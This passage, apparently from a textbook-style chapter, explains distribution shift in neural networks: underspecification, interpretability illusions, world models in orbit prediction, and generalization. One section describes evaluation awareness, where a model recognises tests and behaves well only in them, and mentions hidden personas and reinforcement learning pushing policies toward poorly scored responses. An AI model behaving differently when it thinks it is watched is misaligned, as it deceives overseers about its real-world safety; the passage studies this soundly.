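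Developers could have found this gap by counting the pairings of position and digit in the training data. Ten of the thirty possible pairings never occurred. If all digits were equally likely after release, the correct answer would fall among those ten 33 per cent of the time.

When nobody can list the missing combinations, developers can use a score that flags unfamiliar inputs. The simplest is the network's highest softmax probability, but a network can be confidently wrong on inputs far from its training data. Another is the energy, which in its basic form is

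E(x) = −log Σ exp(z_k),

where the z_k are the scores that go into the softmax. Scores of 12 and 5 give the same probabilities as scores of 7 and 0, but the energies are −12 and −7. Familiar inputs often have lower energy, so the second input would look more suspicious. Someone still has to choose a threshold, and a detector that rejects every image from a new hospital scanner avoids errors by making the system useless there. The pointer images would be a hard case, since every digit in them is familiar.

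Reinforcement learning can itself create this kind of shift by moving a policy towards responses that its reward model has rarely or never scored. In extreme cases, the reward errors on those responses may be heavy-tailed.

### Variables that stayed fixed in training

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training process underspecified if it can produce many systems that do equally well on the training distribution. These systems may behave differently when something that was constant during training changes.

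Their simplest example is an epidemic. The number of infected people, I, changes at the rate

dI/dt = β(I/N)S − I/D,

where N is the population, S is the number of people still susceptible, β is the transmission rate and D is how long an infection lasts. Early on, almost everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and infections grow at the rate β − 1/D. Early data therefore reveal this difference but not β or D separately. Suppose that β is 0.3 per day and D is 10 days, or that β is 0.7 and D is 2. Growth is 0.2 per day in both cases. But when susceptible people start to run out, the first epidemic peaks with 30 per cent of the population infected at once and the second with less than 5 per cent. A forecaster who fits the early data perfectly could end up with either pair of values, depending on where the fitting procedure starts.

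Neural networks have far more parameters that training can leave undetermined. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, that differed only in their random seed. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network pre-trained on many more images, changing only the seed and the starting values of the fine-tuned layer. They tested the copies on ordinary photographs and on strongly distorted versions. The table gives average accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

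| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied about 24 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. Accuracy on ordinary images did little to predict which copies would be most accurate on distorted ones. The larger network was much more accurate on distorted images, but its copies still varied.

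Language models show the same problem. D'Amour and colleagues trained models to judge how similar two sentences are. The models' ratings all had correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 with human judgements. But the correlation between their gender associations for various jobs and the actual share of women in those jobs ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. More recently, Dubiński and colleagues trained ten models with the same inoculation prompt, and these also differed widely in how often a hidden persona appeared.

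Training several copies of a model from different random seeds, then testing them under changed conditions, can therefore give early warning of failure. The test doesn't always require labelled data, since copies that disagree can't all be right. Pairs of ResNet-50 copies disagreed on 25 per cent of ordinary images and 51 per cent of images showing the same kinds of object in unusual settings. A developer could measure disagreement on unlabelled inputs from the place where the system will operate.

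Disagreement between copies of a network trained with different random seeds shows what training left open. Agreement is less informative, because the copies may all have learned the same wrong thing. D'Amour and colleagues describe a skin-lesion classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. The marks helped predict the diagnosis in the training data, so any well-trained copy would probably use them and fail in the same way without them.

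### Simplified accounts that miss what matters later

A researcher's description of a network sometimes fails on inputs that differ from the training data, even though the network itself still performs well. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* by replacing part of a network with a simpler version and comparing the result with the original network.

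They first trained small transformers to close brackets correctly in sequences with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. A transformer uses attention to draw on earlier positions in a sequence. Each position has a query and a key, both lists of numbers, and attention goes mainly to positions whose keys match the current query. The researchers simplified the second layer's queries and keys either by keeping only the few directions along which they varied most, or by sorting them into clusters and replacing each with the centre of its cluster. They chose the directions and clusters using 1,000 training sequences.

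One study measured how faithfully a simplified network matched the original by comparing their predictions and attention patterns. On familiar bracket structures, a simplified version using just four directions made the same prediction as the original nearly 100 per cent of the time. On unfamiliar structures, the original remained almost perfect, but the simplified version often made different predictions. A researcher who trusted the simplified version would have wrongly expected the original to fail on some of these structures.

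A third simplification erred in the opposite direction. It put all attention on the single best match, whereas the original spread some of it over other positions. This version matched the original's behaviour on unfamiliar structures, but it did slightly better than the original on sequences nested more deeply than in training, so it did not predict the original's behaviour there.

The gap also appeared in larger networks that predicted the next character of computer code. Friedman and colleagues trained these on Java and tested them on JavaScript, PHP and Go, simplifying one attention head (one of several attention units that work in parallel) at a time. The gap was largest for a head that helps to copy words from earlier in the code. When the next character belonged to a repeated word and the original network predicted it correctly, the simplified version agreed 75 per cent of the time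 in Java and as little as 61 per cent in the unfamiliar languages. The gap was small for spaces and common keywords, which depend more on nearby text, and there was no clear gap on more deeply nested Java.

An idealised model of a policy can fit well in training and fail elsewhere if it leaves out a quantity that hardly varied in training. Suppose that a network's output is x₁ + x₂, and that the two quantities vary independently. In training, x₁ has a standard deviation of 1 and x₂ of only 0.05, so a description that drops x₂ accounts for 99.75 per cent of the variation in the output. If x₂ later varies as much as x₁, the same description accounts for 50 per cent. Dimension reduction carries this risk because it keeps whatever varied most in the sample, which may not be what matters on new inputs.

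Friedman and colleagues suggest that including more varied data when choosing the directions might narrow the gap, but a feature can matter and still vary little. A more direct check is to compare the description with the network on several kinds of unfamiliar input and report each result separately. Friedman and colleagues simplified small networks one component at a time, and they expect that simplifying a whole circuit could widen the gap.

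### Accurate prediction without the underlying law

Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses and could predict where a planet would go. Newton's laws explain the ellipses and apply to problems that Kepler's description doesn't cover, such as calculating forces. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that has learned to predict orbits is more like Kepler's description or Newton's laws.

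Researchers trained a transformer on simulated orbits, and it predicted planets' paths accurately even in solar systems it had not seen. They then fine-tuned it on a small dataset to predict the gravitational force at each point of an orbit. A network that used Newton's laws should have learned this easily, but this one predicted the forces poorly. When the researchers searched for a formula that fitted its predictions, they found a nonsensical law of gravity, and a different one for each sample of solar systems. They conclude that the network had learned a collection of rules of thumb, each suited to a particular task.

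Vafa and colleagues fine-tune a network many times on small artificial datasets in which the answer depends only on the underlying state. In Othello, the state is the board position, which different sequences of moves can produce. A network that uses the board should give the same answer for two sequences that lead to the same position, and usually different answers for different positions. The second condition is needed because a network that always gave the same answer would meet the first. Vafa and colleagues found that their Othello networks tended to group positions by which moves were legal next, the only information they had needed in training.

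This complicates the earlier evidence that Othello networks represent the board internally. A researcher may be able to read several descriptions of the state from a network's activity, but Vafa and colleagues point out that reading one doesn't show that the network uses it. Fine-tuning the network on a small new task tests more directly whether it does. Networks that did better on Vafa and colleagues' test also did better when fine-tuned for other tasks that depended on the same state.

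*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure on orbits to the design of the experiment. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens, with nothing to indicate that neighbouring tokens stood for neighbouring places. It had to learn this from 20 billion tokens of data, and only partly succeeded. The best linear estimate of position from its token representations accounted for 86 per cent of the variation, but reduced a circular orbit to four blurred clouds. Gravity depends on distance, which is hard to calculate from such a map.

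In smaller experiments on waves, Liu and colleagues found that the unexplained share of the variation grew with the number of tokens V and shrank with the amount of data D, roughly as V^1.33/D^1.15. Doubling the number of tokens would require about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good. The researchers avoided this problem by giving the network continuous coordinates. Small errors then tended to build up as the network predicted successive positions, so the researchers added noise to the training inputs to make it more robust. With these changes, the network learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler did.

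To get something closer to Newton, they also restricted the network to the most recent positions. If r is a planet's position, a its acceleration and Δt a short interval, then

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt².

Two recent positions supply the first two terms, but the network has to compute the acceleration, which is the gravitational force per unit of mass. A network that is given a long stretch of orbit can avoid this by fitting an ellipse and extending it. When the network was given only a short window, Liu and colleagues found representations of force inside it. Transformers can therefore learn something like the law, but they can also predict well without it. The researchers could tell when they had found the law because they already knew which one they were looking for.

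### Tests that a system can recognise

Developers rely on tests to find these problems, but a test is also a sample from a particular distribution. Its scenario may be tidier than real work, use invented names, or offer an obvious opportunity to misbehave. Evaluation awareness is a system's ability to tell from such features that it is being tested. If the system's behaviour depends on these features, test results will not carry over to ordinary use. This can happen without any plan to deceive, because training can teach a system different habits for different settings.

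Suppose a model recognises 90 per cent of tests and mistakes 10 per cent of real conversations for tests. It behaves well whenever it classifies a conversation as a test, and badly in 20 per cent of the remaining cases. Developers will see bad behaviour in 2 per cent of tests, while users will see it in 18 per cent of conversations. Running more tests of the same kind only measures the 2 per cent more precisely. If the model improves to detect 99 per cent of tests, the rate in tests falls to 0.2 per cent, although the model is no safer in use.

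Researchers can measure whether a model recognises tests by asking it to sort transcripts into tests and real use, or by looking for remarks about testing in its reasoning. Neither measure is enough to forecast its behaviour, because a model might recognise tests without behaving differently in them, or might respond to a feature of tests that it never mentions.

OpenAI's training in beneficial traits brought smaller gains on evaluations built from real user traffic. This might be partly because models can recognise tests, but those evaluations also differed in content. Dubiński and colleagues provide clearer evidence about cause, because the same questions revealed misalignment with coding prompts but almost none without them. However, the cue in their study was computer code rather than signs of a test.

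The best warning would come from pairs of prompts that set the same task, one with the usual signs of a test and one without. If the model behaves differently on the two, the test results need a correction, or at least a caveat. Ranking tests by how closely they resemble real use would also help, by showing whether bad behaviour is more common in the more realistic ones. Both checks assume that developers know which features the model responds to, but a real conversation may differ from even the best imitation in ways they haven't noticed.

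### Regularities that survived a shift

Networks do sometimes apply a rule correctly to cases left out of training. Zhang and colleagues found this in another version of their pointer task, where the input was a row of 11 digits. The first digit pointed to a group of neighbouring digits, and the answer was the last digit of their sum. With groups of three, they removed every training example in which the group was 0, 1 and 2 in any order, then tested the networks only on those groups. The networks that trained successfully answered every test example correctly.

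Unlike in the image task, a shortcut in the digit task would have caused errors during training. In the image task, a network could refuse to answer 1, 2 or 3 when the pointer was 0 and never make a training error as a result. In the digit task, the missing groups all add up to 3, but so do 94 other groups if only the last digit of the sum counts, so a network that avoided the answer 3 would have made many errors in training. The missing groups were also only 6 of 1,000 possible ones.

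Zhang and colleagues left failed runs out of their result. That is reasonable if failure is visible during training, as it was when training accuracy stayed low. In related experiments, however, some runs reached 100 per cent training accuracy and still did badly on new examples. Those runs had typically learned more slowly than the successful ones, so learning speed gave some indication of the failure even though final training accuracy did not.

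Shifts also do less harm when they affect something simple. Simchowitz and colleagues study predictions that add a contribution from a simple feature to one from a complex feature. The network can learn the simple contribution very accurately, even if the complex one remains rough. Suppose that the training error is 0.01, of which only 0.0001 comes from the simple contribution. After release, some combinations of features are 50 times as common, but no value of the complex feature is more than twice as common. The standard bound allows an error of 0.5. Their bound treats the two contributions separately and gives

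2 × (50 × 0.0001 + 2 × 0.0099) ≈ 0.05.

The bound applies only if the correct relationship stays the same and training included every relevant combination at least occasionally. The paper's experiments on image recognition and imitation learning also found that networks were more resilient to shifts in simpler features than in more complex ones. For a robot that carries loads over rough ground, this suggests asking whether the load or the terrain is harder to learn from before deciding which new conditions to worry about.

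Varied training data can make a shortcut less accurate than a stable feature, depending on how much the shortcut's reliability varies. Suppose that a stable medical sign gives the right diagnosis 90 per cent of the time everywhere, while a mark left by the scanner gives it 95 per cent of the time at one hospital. A system trained only there, and able to use just one of the two, would do better with the mark. If a second hospital supplies half of the data and the mark is right 70 per cent of the time there, the mark's average accuracy falls to 82.5 per cent, below that of the stable sign. If the mark is right 87 per cent of the time at the second hospital, its average is 91 per cent, still above the stable sign's. Even then, training to maximise accuracy at the worst hospital would favour the stable sign. Zhao stresses that such methods protect only against kinds of variation that the training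 data contain.

In these cases the correct rule stayed the same after the shift, and training had already penalised the alternatives or left little error in the part that shifted. Both outcomes occurred in one network, the CoinRun agent. It still avoided hazards when the coin moved, because it had met hazards in many arrangements during training and had always lost the reward when it jumped badly. But it still confused the coin with the end of the level, because that mistake had never reduced its reward in training.
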